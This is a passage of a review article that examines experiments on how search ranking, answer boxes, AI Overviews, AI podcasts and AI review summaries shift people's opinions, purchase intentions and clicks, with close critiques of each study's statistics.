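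| Ranking bias | Share of clicked pages that were supporting (supporting side first / opposing side first) | Attitude change (supporting side first / opposing side first) | Average move toward the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 | 0.09 |
| Extreme | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 | 0.34 |

Opinions moved more toward the favoured side as the ranking became more biased. In the extreme condition, the groups shown the two versions ended 0.67 points apart (p = 0.01, d about 0.48). So the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that ranking had no influence on opinion.

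It doesn't firmly establish an influence either. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the extreme and little-bias gaps about 7% of the time, assuming each version went to half of its group. The comparison was also exploratory, and the team used a stricter significance threshold of 0.006 for its nine planned tests.

Participants were also spread unevenly across topics. They could only receive a question on which they had mild views, and 209 of the 364 were asked whether obesity is a disease, while only nine received the question about zoos. The obesity question is partly a matter of definition, so the results may not generalize well to questions of policy. With only nine people on zoos, the experiment had almost no chance of detecting differences between topics.

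### Reading explains most of the gap

Even if the ranking did change opinions, it may have done so entirely through what people clicked. Around 55% of participants opened the first result, while roughly 15% opened each result from the sixth down. Because all five pages for one side were at the top, people opened more pages from that side, even though the full list was balanced. Position bias is usually stronger. In earlier research, only about 3% of people clicked the tenth result, so ordinary searchers would probably read an even more one-sided selection.

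The larger the share of supporting pages among someone's clicks, the more favourable their attitude tended to become (correlation 0.34). Given the published spread of the data, this implies that someone who opened only supporting pages would end up about 1.3 points more favourable than someone who opened only opposing ones. The two extreme rankings differed by 42 percentage points in the share of supporting pages clicked, which predicts an attitude gap of about 0.55 points. The actual gap was 0.67, so the pages people opened could account for most of it.

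This calculation assumes that reading caused the change. People chose their own pages, and someone already coming to favour an idea might have opened more pages supporting it. Draws and colleagues found that participants' initial leanings did not predict which side's pages they opened. But all the participants began with mild views, and their leanings could have changed during the search.

The most direct test for an order effect comes from the 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side. Among them, which side the ranking favoured made no detectable difference (p = 0.85). This is consistent with order having no influence of its own, but the group is too small to rule out a gap of half a point. Some of them also saw the little-bias ranking, where neither side really came first. The researchers did not record the order in which people opened pages, so they could test the effect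 of a page's position in the list but not the effect of reading it first.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* found a similar pattern. It estimated how far opinions move on a seven-point scale when a list of results goes from the most balanced order to the most biased. With artificial documents, about a tenth of participants opened a result, and the estimate was 0.06 points. With real web pages, 44% opened one, and the estimate was 0.14. Among people who opened at least one result, it was 0.37. If only those people changed their opinions, by 0.37 points each, the average changes across all participants would be about 0.04 and 0.16, close to the estimates. The estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that seeing a biased list of titles was enough to change opinions.

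### What randomly ordered hotels add

Opinion experiments measure how rank affects clicks with a few hundred people. The travel site Expedia provided much more data. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), a dissertation that later became a journal article, analysed 166,036 Expedia hotel searches from eight months in 2012 and 2013. About a third of the searches returned hotels in random order, and the rest used Expedia's normal ranking.

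In ordinary sales data, people click on and book the top hotels more often, but that may be partly because Expedia puts the hotels that suit them best at the top. When the order is random, the top hotels are no better on average than the ones below, so any difference in clicks comes from position.

In the randomly ordered searches, higher-placed hotels sold more rooms only because more people clicked on them. The average hotel received a click about 4% of the times it appeared, and hotels in the top five positions were about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels below the twentieth. After a click, position made little difference to whether people booked. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the rate for the top five positions was within about half a percentage point of the rate below the twentieth.

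Under Expedia's normal ranking, higher-placed hotels received more clicks and also more bookings per click. The random order shows that the extra bookings per click came from the hotels themselves, though someone with only the normal-ranking data could easily conclude that a high rank makes customers like a hotel more.

Ursu also investigated whether people click near the top because they expect better hotels there or because looking further down takes effort. Expedia often reserved the fifth position, and a few lower ones, for an advertisement offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. The advertisement pushed the next hotel down the page without changing its place among the ranked hotels. People were less likely to click a hotel that had been pushed down, which suggests that effort matters. The advertisement might also have drawn some attention to itself, so the test isn't conclusive. The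 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) estimates the average effect of position at $1.92, in data where the average room cost about $160 a night. That is less than earlier estimates from data without randomisation.

Effort can affect what people choose to view even without a ranking. In *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search*, Smith, Ralph and colleagues (2019) gave students six unlabelled videos and five minutes to watch as much as they could before a memory test. Some videos started immediately, while others took up to 30 seconds to load. The students tended to abandon and avoid the slow ones, even though they knew the test would cover every video.

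The hotel data have limits as evidence about opinions. They include only searches with at least one click, and Expedia oversampled searches that ended in a booking. People who clicked far down the list may have been unusually determined or have seen something unusually attractive, which could hide a small advantage for the top hotels. Only 7% of searches included two or more clicks, so few customers had the chance to show an order effect in the usual sense, which requires reading several things and giving the first more weight. The data do show that a high position didn't make a hotel more appealing once someone had opened its page.

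### Changing the mix instead of the order

If people respond mainly to what they read, changing the mix of available pages should change their opinions. *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs* (Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto, 2014) tested this before the first SEME paper appeared. It used customised versions of Google in which the share of results from anti-vaccination websites ranged from none to all. Participants typed their own search terms and did not know the results had been manipulated. Those who received more anti-vaccination pages knew less about vaccination afterwards, feared side effects more and acknowledged fewer benefits.

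In a pilot with 39 students, the customised search engines returned pages from only one side, so the order of the two sides could not affect what students believed. Students who received only anti-vaccination pages still became more worried about side effects. However, the pro-vaccination pages came largely from health authorities and certified medical sites, so they were more accurate as well as more favourable. The experiments show that the selection of pages changes beliefs, but they do not show how large the change would be if both sides' pages were equally accurate.

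*From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds of change. It analysed data from 483 Americans on six topics, including abortion, gun control and obesity. Each person used a page of search results and listened to an AI-generated podcast about the same topic. Some started with the results page and others with the podcast. The biased results pages had five results for each side, in the extreme order from the 2021 experiment. The biased podcasts focused on sources from one side. Participants rated their attitude on a seven-point scale before, between and after the two.

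The table shows how much more favourable attitudes became with each version than with a neutral version of the same page or podcast. A steering effect would produce a positive number for supporting versions and a negative one for opposing versions.

| What participants had just used | Supporting version | Opposing version |
|---|---|---|
| Results page, first | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Results page, second | −0.28 | −0.17 |
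| Podcast, first | +0.64 (p = 0.04) | −0.44 |
| Podcast, second | +0.17 | −0.51 (p = 0.02) |

All four podcast figures are in the direction of the podcast's slant, and they average 0.44 points. Three of the four figures for results pages run against the ranking bias, and none of the four is statistically significant. People's views appear to have changed with what they heard, but not with the order of the same ten results.

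Some of this difference may come from the format. A listener can't skip to the other side's argument, and a conversation between two friendly voices may persuade people in ways that a list of links doesn't. The results pages also included a short AI overview of all ten sources, which may have given everyone a similar summary regardless of how the links were ordered. Only two of the eight comparisons were significant, and neither p-value was far below 0.05, so this is only moderate evidence.

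Wang and colleagues' model doesn't support the finding they emphasise, that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more. The coefficient they cite (p = 0.034) describes how the two groups' attitudes differed before anyone had read or heard anything. The coefficients that would show a difference in later change were not significant.

### Three searches instead of one

An experiment with repeated searches complicates the case for exposure. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) had 1,321 people make three searches in a row about zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networks. Participants had to open at least three results per search and rated their attitude after each one. They all began with an opinion, whereas participants in the 2021 experiment had mild views. The biased pages favoured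 the participant's opinion, and other pages favoured the opposite one.

The pages strongly affected what people read. On a balanced page, 93% of participants opened results from both sides, compared with 27% when the top six results all took the same side. Yet Wang and Liu found no significant difference in attitude change between sessions with different amounts of bias. Most biased sessions also included at least one balanced page, which would have diluted any effect. Even so, an exposure effect as strong as the 2021 correlation implies should have been easy to detect in a sample this size, unless people with firmer opinions respond less to what they read.

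Attitudes changed most after the first search. The average size of the change was 0.81 points, compared with 0.38 after the second search and 0.40 after the third. There are simpler explanations for this than an order effect in which early information counts most. The early movement was mainly toward neutral and did not detectably depend on how biased the session was. People who give an extreme answer once can only repeat it or moderate it the next time, so some drift toward the middle is likely whatever they read. Wang and Liu also suggest that a demand effect may have contributed. A group that answered the question four times without searching would have shown how much of the 0.81-point change was due to the search results.

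Together, the experiments give good evidence that rank affects which results people open, and reasonable evidence that one-sided reading shifts the opinions of people with mild views. They give almost no evidence that a result is more persuasive just because it comes first, although none had enough people reading balanced material to rule out a small effect.

### When there is one answer and no list

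When a chatbot answers without links, users no longer choose which results to open, so position bias can't affect that choice. The system may still search the web and rank what it finds, but it then selects which pages to draw on. People who see a list of results can still open the ones at the bottom. Even with the extreme order in the 2021 experiment, 26% to 32% of the pages that people opened came from the side ranked at the bottom. A one-sided chatbot answer without links gives users nothing from the other side to open.

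With a single AI answer, exposure effects would apply fully, because the answer's mix of arguments is all that the person reads. To judge whether a list of search results is fair, a researcher has to estimate how attention falls from one rank to the next. For a single answer, it is more useful to measure how much of the text supports each side and how accurate it is. A lopsided mix could matter a great deal for people with mild views, though the three-search experiment suggests it may matter less for people who have already made up their minds.

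In an AI answer, order effects would have to come from the order of the points within it. The experiments with lists give little reason to expect that swapping two paragraphs would matter much to someone who reads both. But many people stop early, and someone who reads only the first two sentences of a balanced answer sees only one side, so position bias can occur within the text too. Position can also affect whether people notice an answer at all when it shares a page with links, which is why Xu and colleagues placed some of their AI summaries at the top of the page and others in the middle.

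The hotel data suggest that people overlook alternatives largely because finding them takes effort. People only have to scroll a little on a results page, whereas with a chatbot they have to think to ask for the other side and then type the question. A link to the opposing case would reduce that effort, but it could change opinions only among the people who open it.

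## What happens when the page gives one answer above the links?

Google began placing a single extracted answer above its links in 2014. In 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, in which a language model summarises several web pages. Google says that more than 2 billion people now encounter these summaries, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the text. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Australia's ADM+S Centre, analysed more than 17,000 Google results from April to June 2025. Nearly half of the searches about politics and news produced an AI Overview, according to the centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026).

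The links remain underneath, so an answer at the top could add to their influence or make them irrelevant.

### Answer boxes and the Australian election

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans. The first two reused the Kadoodle search engine and the contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott.

In the first experiment, 421 people saw results ranked in favour of one candidate. For 213 of them, a box above the results favoured the same candidate. It opened with a sentence such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and then quoted a web page that made her opponent look bad.

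VMP, the relative increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.34). People who saw a box clicked on 21% fewer results, an average of 3.35 instead of 4.25. They also searched for 240 seconds instead of 254, but chance could easily explain that too (p = 0.56). The data therefore support only the fall in clicks, although Epstein and colleagues write in their discussion that the box increased the influence of the results and shortened the search.

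The second experiment tested whether the biased results had already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded. All 177 participants saw a balanced list, in which pages for Gillard alternated with pages for Abbott. For 119 of them, a biased box appeared above the list, and their VMP was 38.6%. If about half of them initially preferred the favoured candidate, support rose by around 19 percentage points. Clicks fell by 14% and search time rose by 8%, but neither change was statistically significant.

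A box of a few sentences produced almost as high a VMP as five pages of biased results, but the candidates' ratings changed much less. In the first experiment, people who saw a box formed a far worse impression of the disfavoured candidate, and the gap between the two candidates widened by 2.8 points on the ten-point scale. In the second, it widened by only 0.6 points, which Epstein and colleagues treat as not significant. They explain that the box contained almost no information about the candidates.

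If so, it is unclear what the votes measured. People saw a box naming one candidate as the better one, and a few minutes later they reported on a questionnaire which candidate they would vote for. Some may have followed the box's advice because they had nothing better to go on, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### A voice assistant with no links

The third experiment replaced the list of search results with spoken answers. Its 1,138 participants asked Dyslexa, an imitation of Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, about the 2019 Australian election between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Their average familiarity with either candidate was barely above 1 out of 10. They chose one, four or six questions from a list of ten.

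The answers favouring each candidate were nearly identical except for the names. When participants asked Dyslexa who wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, one group heard that Morrison did, while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Another group heard the reverse. In some groups, the second answer favoured the other candidate, to disguise the bias. Control groups heard answers that alternated between the candidates, and their support for each candidate changed by 7% or less.

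The table shows the results from all three experiments for the people who received biased material. The last column is the average move toward the favoured candidate on a scale from −5 to +5.

| What people received | People | VMP | Move on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased results, no box | 208 | 44.1% | 1.96 |
| Biased results and a biased box | 213 | 48.7% | 1.89 |
| Balanced results and a biased box | 119 | 38.6% | 0.89 |
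| One biased spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% | 1.09 |
| Four biased answers | 153 | 59.5% | 2.42 |
| Four answers, one for the other side | 156 | 59.2% | 1.48 |
| Six biased answers | 145 | 65.8% | 2.46 |
| Six answers, one for the other side | 154 | 50.0% | 2.06 |

The two measures sometimes give different results. The box in the second experiment had most of the effect of a biased ranking when measured by VMP, but less than half when measured on the scale. VMP also showed no effect from including one contrary answer out of four, although the shift on the scale was 39% smaller. The scale better measures how far opinions moved, because VMP counts someone who barely crosses the midpoint the same as someone who becomes certain. The scale also shows almost no difference between four biased answers and six.

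Swapping the names was a good design choice because neither candidate could benefit from having better arguments, but at least one group heard false claims. An American who believes that one candidate wants closer ties with the United States and the other wants more trade with Russia has a reason to prefer the first. Epstein and colleagues also avoided divisive subjects such as abortion, where the same answer would attract some people and repel others. The experiment shows that people who know nothing about two politicians will use a machine's answers, but not how far a machine's selection of true statements could sway them.

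Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in an American election with 150 million voters, 10% of them undecided. The calculation uses the VMP of 39% from the second experiment, in which people chose between two foreign candidates they barely knew. The VMPs of 10% to 15% that the group found with well-known candidates would give 0.75 to 1.1 million votes. Even this lower estimate assumes that every undecided voter relies on such answers and that all the answers favour the same side.

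### Taking over the snippet's reasons

Bink and colleagues used more realistic answer boxes, with paragraphs taken from real web pages about three questions: whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist and whether students should have to wear uniforms. All 182 participants had a neutral or mild view on the question they received.

The page for each question had ten results, alternating between the two sides. The same four results, two on each side, always filled the top four places. The experiment varied only which of them came first and appeared as a featured snippet, with a longer extract and the key phrase in bold. Participants could open any result, but only 18% clicked on anything, and about half of all clicks went to the featured result. Most people therefore formed their opinion from the results page alone.

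On a seven-point scale, people who saw a snippet in favour became 0.55 points more favourable, and those who saw one against became 0.28 points less favourable (d = 0.70). Only 14% of people who began with a mild view and saw a snippet opposing it changed their view to match.

Bink and colleagues also let participants explain their position in their own words before and after the search. One of the researchers sorted the explanations into seven types of reasoning, such as moral (what is fair), economic (what creates value) and functional (what works). Of the 99 people who had not used the snippet's type of reasoning before the search, 32 (32%) used it afterwards, compared with the 14% expected if all seven types were equally likely.

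Bink and colleagues acknowledge that treating every type of reason as equally likely is a strong assumption. People may object to school uniforms on moral grounds far more often than on ecological ones, whatever they have just read, and one explanation could contain several types of reason. A better baseline would be how often people gave the same type of reason after seeing the same ten results with a different result featured.

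The written answers still suggest how a snippet can influence someone who thinks carefully. One participant first thought of intellectual property as a matter of artistic creation. After reading about essential products, the participant concluded that governments must step in for the common good. The search had changed which cases came to mind. Other participants were more resistant, and one complained that the snippet did not seem to come from a reputable source.

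Because every page had a snippet, the experiment can't show whether people's views would have shifted less with ten plain links. It compares one featured answer with its opposite. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment, does the same for ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. AI search answers for and against the system strongly affected people's attitudes toward it.

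### AI summaries on four health debates

Xu and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment that included a group who saw no answer above the links. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 American adults, a sample representative by age, sex and party. Each person looked at one mock results page for a query such as "what should I know about raw milk?". The other topics were water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food.

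The control group of 396 people saw only the twelve results, in random order. Four other groups of about 400 each also saw an AI summary, which gave either benefits or harms and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. Everyone then rated their attitude, how likely they were to act on it, and their support for a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk.

The table shows the effect of each summary compared with no summary, as d. Positive numbers are moves toward the favourable side of the issue, and negative numbers toward the unfavourable side.

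| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Likelihood of acting | +0.09 (p = 0.15) | −0.21 |
| Policy view | +0.04 (p = 0.49) | −0.23 |

The signs in the policy row depend on how Xu and colleagues scored the answers. They asked people about support for restrictions, yet the average score fell after people read about harms. That fits the researchers' conclusion only if a lower score means more support for restrictions.

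Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries moved all three outcomes toward the stance each summary took. This is clearly right for attitudes, but for the other two outcomes it depends on a joint test, which checks whether the benefit and harm summaries could both have had no effect. A single effective summary is enough to pass that test, and here it was the summary of harms. The team had preregistered a separate comparison of each summary with the control group, and disclosed that it later switched to the joint test. By the original standard, the summary of benefits changed only attitudes.

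Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in strength between the two summaries, either for the likelihood of acting (p = 0.27) or for policy views (p = 0.10), so the results don't show that harms are more persuasive than benefits.

Much of the apparent difference between an effect of 0.25 and Bink and colleagues' 0.70 or a VMP of 38.6% comes from how the researchers calculated them. Bink and colleagues compared two opposite snippets, and the same comparison for Xu and colleagues' two summaries gives a d of about 0.52. The gap between opposite answers was 14% of the attitude scale for the snippets and 15% for the summaries. For Epstein and colleagues' boxes above balanced results, it was about 18% of the voting scale. The experiments' topics and participants differ too much for this similarity to mean a great deal, but the results give no sign that one kind of answer is several times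 as powerful as another.

### Top or middle

Summaries changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle. The difference was 0.15 points for benefits, which could be due to chance, and 0.26 points for harms. Placement had no detectable effect on the likelihood of acting or on policy views. A summary in the middle still moved attitudes about 60% as far as one at the top.

Position bias, the tendency to overlook items lower on the page, seems to explain only part of why the summary had less effect halfway down. Of the people shown a summary in the middle, 73% said they had noticed and read it, compared with 78% of those shown one at the top. If only reading the summary mattered, the middle position should have been about 95% as effective as the top.

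Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. Anchoring would be an order effect, and the experiments with ranked links gave little reason to expect one. The evidence for it here is modest, with an average placement difference of 0.20 points across both kinds of summary and a margin of error of about 0.15. People may also have read a summary at the top more carefully, which a yes-or-no question about reading would not reveal.

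### Familiarity and trust

The summary of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic. Each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale reduced its effect on attitudes by 0.19 points. But familiarity made no detectable difference to the effect of the summary of harms. The result for benefits fits the election experiments, in which rankings had the most influence on choices between unfamiliar candidates, and the ranked-choice voting experiment, in which people who already knew the system changed their views less.

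After reading about benefits, people who trusted AI more changed their attitudes more, by an extra 0.25 points for each additional point of trust. After reading about harms, they changed their intended behaviour and policy views more than people with less trust did, but not their attitudes. By contrast, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports that people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to biased answers. People were more susceptible if they held what psychologists call the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are accurate and objective.

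The timing of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic in advance. But being convinced by the summary might have led people to report more trust in AI. Trust would then appear to increase persuasion even if persuasion had partly caused the trust. The role of trust is best treated as unknown until an experiment measures trust beforehand and reproduces the pattern.

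### A page nobody searched for

Xu and colleagues supplied the question rather than having participants search for themselves. The links didn't work and the web addresses were fictitious, so that nobody would judge a result by its source. Participants answered the attitude questions straight away, while the summary was still fresh in their minds.

The dead links may matter less than they appear to. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans, found that people click on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits. When an overview appears, they also click less overall and more often end their browsing session on that page.

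It matters more that the experiment's participants had been told to look at the page. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, an interview study, five people said they skipped the summaries, and most of those who read them were sceptical. Nobody reported ending a search there, but the browsing records suggest that many people do, so what interviewees say may not match what they do. About a quarter of the experiment's participants did not report reading the summary. If real searchers skip it more often than that, the average effect outside the laboratory would be smaller. Someone deciding whether to give a child raw milk may also read more critically than someone earning a dollar for a short survey.

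### What a balanced summary would have added

Xu and colleagues did not show any group a balanced summary, so they could not separate the effect of the slant from the effect of seeing a summary at all. Any short, tidy text might make a topic seem more familiar or more settled.

Their results partly substitute for a test of a balanced summary. The two summaries moved attitudes by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, so the control group ended up almost exactly midway between the two groups that read them. If a balanced summary would also have left readers at that midpoint, nearly all of the effect came from the slant. But it might not have, because readers who see benefits and harms side by side may give the harms more weight, as people often do with risks.

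Balance would also be hard to define for these topics. The control page gave equal space to the benefits and harms of raw milk, and some of the material was wrong, so the team debriefed the people who had seen it. A summary of the harms might have brought readers' beliefs closer to the medical evidence than the even-handed page did. Asking a model for a summary without specifying a side would not have solved the problem, because such summaries can be slanted too. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports this for summaries of history.

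*How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?* (Wang, 2025), a preregistered master's thesis, did include neutral versions. The 324 participants received search results, an AI summary or an AI podcast, in a supporting, neutral or opposing version. Attitudes generally moved in the direction of the slant, and the three formats did not differ significantly. But with about 36 people in each of the nine groups, the experiment would probably have missed a small or moderate difference between summaries and links.

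### Framing or information

Xu and colleagues describe their summaries as "benefit-framed" and "harm-framed", but the model selected different facts for each version. The summary of raw milk's benefits covered digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrition, while the summary of its harms covered bacteria, paralysis, kidney failure and bird flu. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of selecting facts than about the effect of how facts are framed.

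The summaries only repeated material from the results, but people who skimmed the page may still have learned from them. Among people who correctly reported whether their page had a summary, half spent 70 seconds or less on the page, a short time for twelve results and a hundred-word summary. Other readers may have given the same facts more weight because they read them twice, or taken the "AI Overview" label to mean that the search engine had weighed the evidence for them.

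These explanations can be tested separately. If people changed their views because they learned facts they had overlooked, adding the missing facts to the summary should bring the two groups closer together. If they did so because they trusted the label, the same paragraph should influence them less without it. To test framing, researchers would need two summaries with the same facts about benefits and harms, one presenting the harms as rare exceptions and the other presenting the benefits as small compensation for the harms. Facts left out of the summaries could not explain any difference between their readers.

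## Do AI summaries change what people choose, and do they choose worse?

Some decisions are easier to judge than changes of opinion on issues such as school uniforms. A buyer who wants the car with the most cargo space for its length can pick the wrong one, and a patient who relies on a treatment that doesn't work has made a mistake. With decisions like these, researchers can test whether a summary informs or misleads people without agreeing on what a balanced answer would contain. Most shopping has no single right answer, but a summary can still lead people to a choice they would not have made after reading the reviews behind it.

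### Choosing a camera for a friend

In 2023, Amazon began testing AI summaries that condense many customer reviews into a paragraph starting with "Customers say". *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied these summaries in a preregistered experiment with 278 people in the United States. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. For each product, they first saw the title, picture and description from the real Amazon page. They then read either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. At every stage, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for the friend.

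Each positive set of reviews contained two five-star and two four-star real reviews, and each negative set contained two one-star and two two-star real reviews. The team edited Amazon's own summaries so that the positive and negative versions described the same features in opposite terms. For example, the positive summary said the camera's autofocus was fast, and the negative one said it was slow. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews. The team randomly assigned each participant to read either the summary first or the reviews first for all four products.

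On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points and their purchase intent 0.61 points toward its verdict. These averages combine very different effects, which the table shows separately. Its figures are the changes for someone whose earlier rating was average, calculated from the team's published regression coefficients.

| Summary | Change in attitude | Change in purchase intent |
|---|---|---|
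| Positive, read before the reviews | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Negative, read before the reviews | −1.48 | −1.35 |
| Positive, read after the reviews | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| Negative, read after the reviews | −0.62 | −0.56 |

A negative summary that came first had about five times the effect of a positive one. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research in which bad reviews affected sales more than good ones. The scale may also be responsible, because someone who starts at 4 out of 5 can rise by only one point but fall by three. Participants had just read the seller's description, which probably left many of them with a favourable view. Xu and colleagues' health summaries moved attitudes about equally in both directions.

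In the shopping experiment, the attitudes of participants who first read opposite summaries ended up 1.78 points apart, or 44% of the scale's range. The equivalent gap in Xu and colleagues' experiment was 15%. Participants in the shopping experiment knew almost nothing else about the product, and the edited summaries were unanimous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real summaries are more measured.

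Ordinary summaries do change the tone of their source, though usually by less than this. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The classification changed in 21.86% of cases. For the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Only 1.6% to 4.0% of the review summaries, depending on the model, switched from positive to negative or the reverse. The models were small or old even in 2025, and each summarised one review at a time rather than hundreds. Even so, the figures suggest that a shopper is much more likely to see a summary that tones down the original than one that reverses it, and *First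 Impressions* tested only reversals.

### When the reviews disagree with the summary

When the AI summary conflicted with the reviews, people sided with the reviews, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. Reviews moved attitudes 0.67 points further when they contradicted the summary than when they agreed with it, while summaries moved attitudes only 0.08 points further when they contradicted the reviews. Both figures include people who read the contradicting source first, before they could know about the conflict, so the effect on those who did know was probably about twice as large.

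Some of the extra movement occurs because, after a negative summary, a rating has little room to fall but plenty of room to recover. That applies to both sources, however, so it can't explain why the reviews gained so much more. When the two conflicted, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after the summary, compared with 23% after the reviews. One participant explained, "I listen to people over AI."

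The order of reading mattered too. In an exploratory comparison, the summary had less influence when people read it second, while reviews had about the same effect in either position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors people's judgment, but this may not explain the result, because reviews should then also have lost influence when they came second. The coefficient the team treats as its test of anchoring pools the two sources, so a general preference for first impressions would largely cancel out of it.

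A better explanation may be that people learn little from a summary after reading four detailed reviews, but still learn a lot from the reviews after reading a summary. Readers may also trust a customer who describes a stuck shutter more than a summary's statement that reliability is poor. Either explanation would make this result compatible with the experiments on ranked links, which found almost no sign that a page persuades more because it comes first.

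Participants usually ranked the reviews as the most helpful source. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. They made the reverse mistake in about 5% of cases. A source can be helpful without changing anyone's mind, so these rankings are only a rough measure of whether people knew what had influenced them.

### Intending to buy and buying

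Participants in *First Impressions* didn't spend any money. Wang and colleagues used the story about a friend to keep participants' own budgets and needs from affecting their answers, but they note that it also removes the personal stake of a real purchase. Someone about to buy a camera might read many more reviews.

Purchase intent closely followed attitude in this experiment, but that is weak evidence that actual purchases would too. People answered the two questions one after the other, on similar scales, and their answers had no consequences for them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, where acting took more effort, the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures.

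Participants also rated each product alone, whereas shoppers normally compare several, all of which may have summaries. If every camera's summary is a little too harsh, buyers may become less enthusiastic but still choose the same camera. Biased summaries change the choice between products only if the bias differs from one product to another. The experiment shows that summaries can change how willing people say they are to buy a product, but not how often summaries would lead them to buy a different one.

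### Two weeks without AI Overviews

Since reviews kept their full effect after a summary, a misleading summary should mostly harm people who don't go on to read the reviews. *First Impressions* can't measure how many people stop at the summary, because it showed every participant the reviews too.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured something close to it on Google. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview from Google's results and moved the links up to fill the gap. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

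Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches, including those where the extension removed it. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites, excluding advertisements, 0.38 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when they didn't. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. In their April 2026 draft, Agarwal and Sen report these differences as a 38% fall in clicks and a 33% rise in searches without a click. The figures are 39.8% and 34.5% in the revised results in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026).

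All four percentages are relative changes and apply only to searches that produce an overview. The rise in searches without a click, for example, was 18 percentage points in the April draft. Across all searches, including the majority without an overview, clicks fell from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, about 19%. Each person made seven or eight fewer visits to outside websites over two weeks.

The random assignment matters because Google doesn't show overviews at random. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap could exist because Google writes overviews for questions a paragraph can answer. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by comparing searches that triggered an overview with searches that would have triggered one. On searches that triggered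 none, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

Clicks fell only when the overview was at the top of the page. There, people clicked 0.32 times per search with the overview and 0.60 times without it. When Google placed the overview lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. But Google chose the position, so the searches with the overview at the top may have differed in other ways from those with it lower down. The highest-ranked links lost the most clicks, and clicks on the sources cited inside the overviews made up for little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that links inside overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks.

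People in AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search. Many of them dropped out or installed other extensions to get the normal page back, so those who remained were no longer a random group. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

These results describe which sources people reach, but not what they believed or chose after a search. The registered plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling and time as its main outcomes, with nothing on beliefs or decisions. The plan aimed for about 1,500 people, and the 1,065 participants are from this experiment, not a second one.

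In a survey after the two weeks, the two groups gave nearly identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. That is a fair reading of the ratings, but they are a poor test of whether people got correct answers, because someone who accepts a false statement has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

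A similar extension could hide the review summaries on a shopping site and record what people order and return. Researchers could then measure purchases instead of stated intentions, and returns would roughly indicate which purchases people regretted.

### Ten medical treatments

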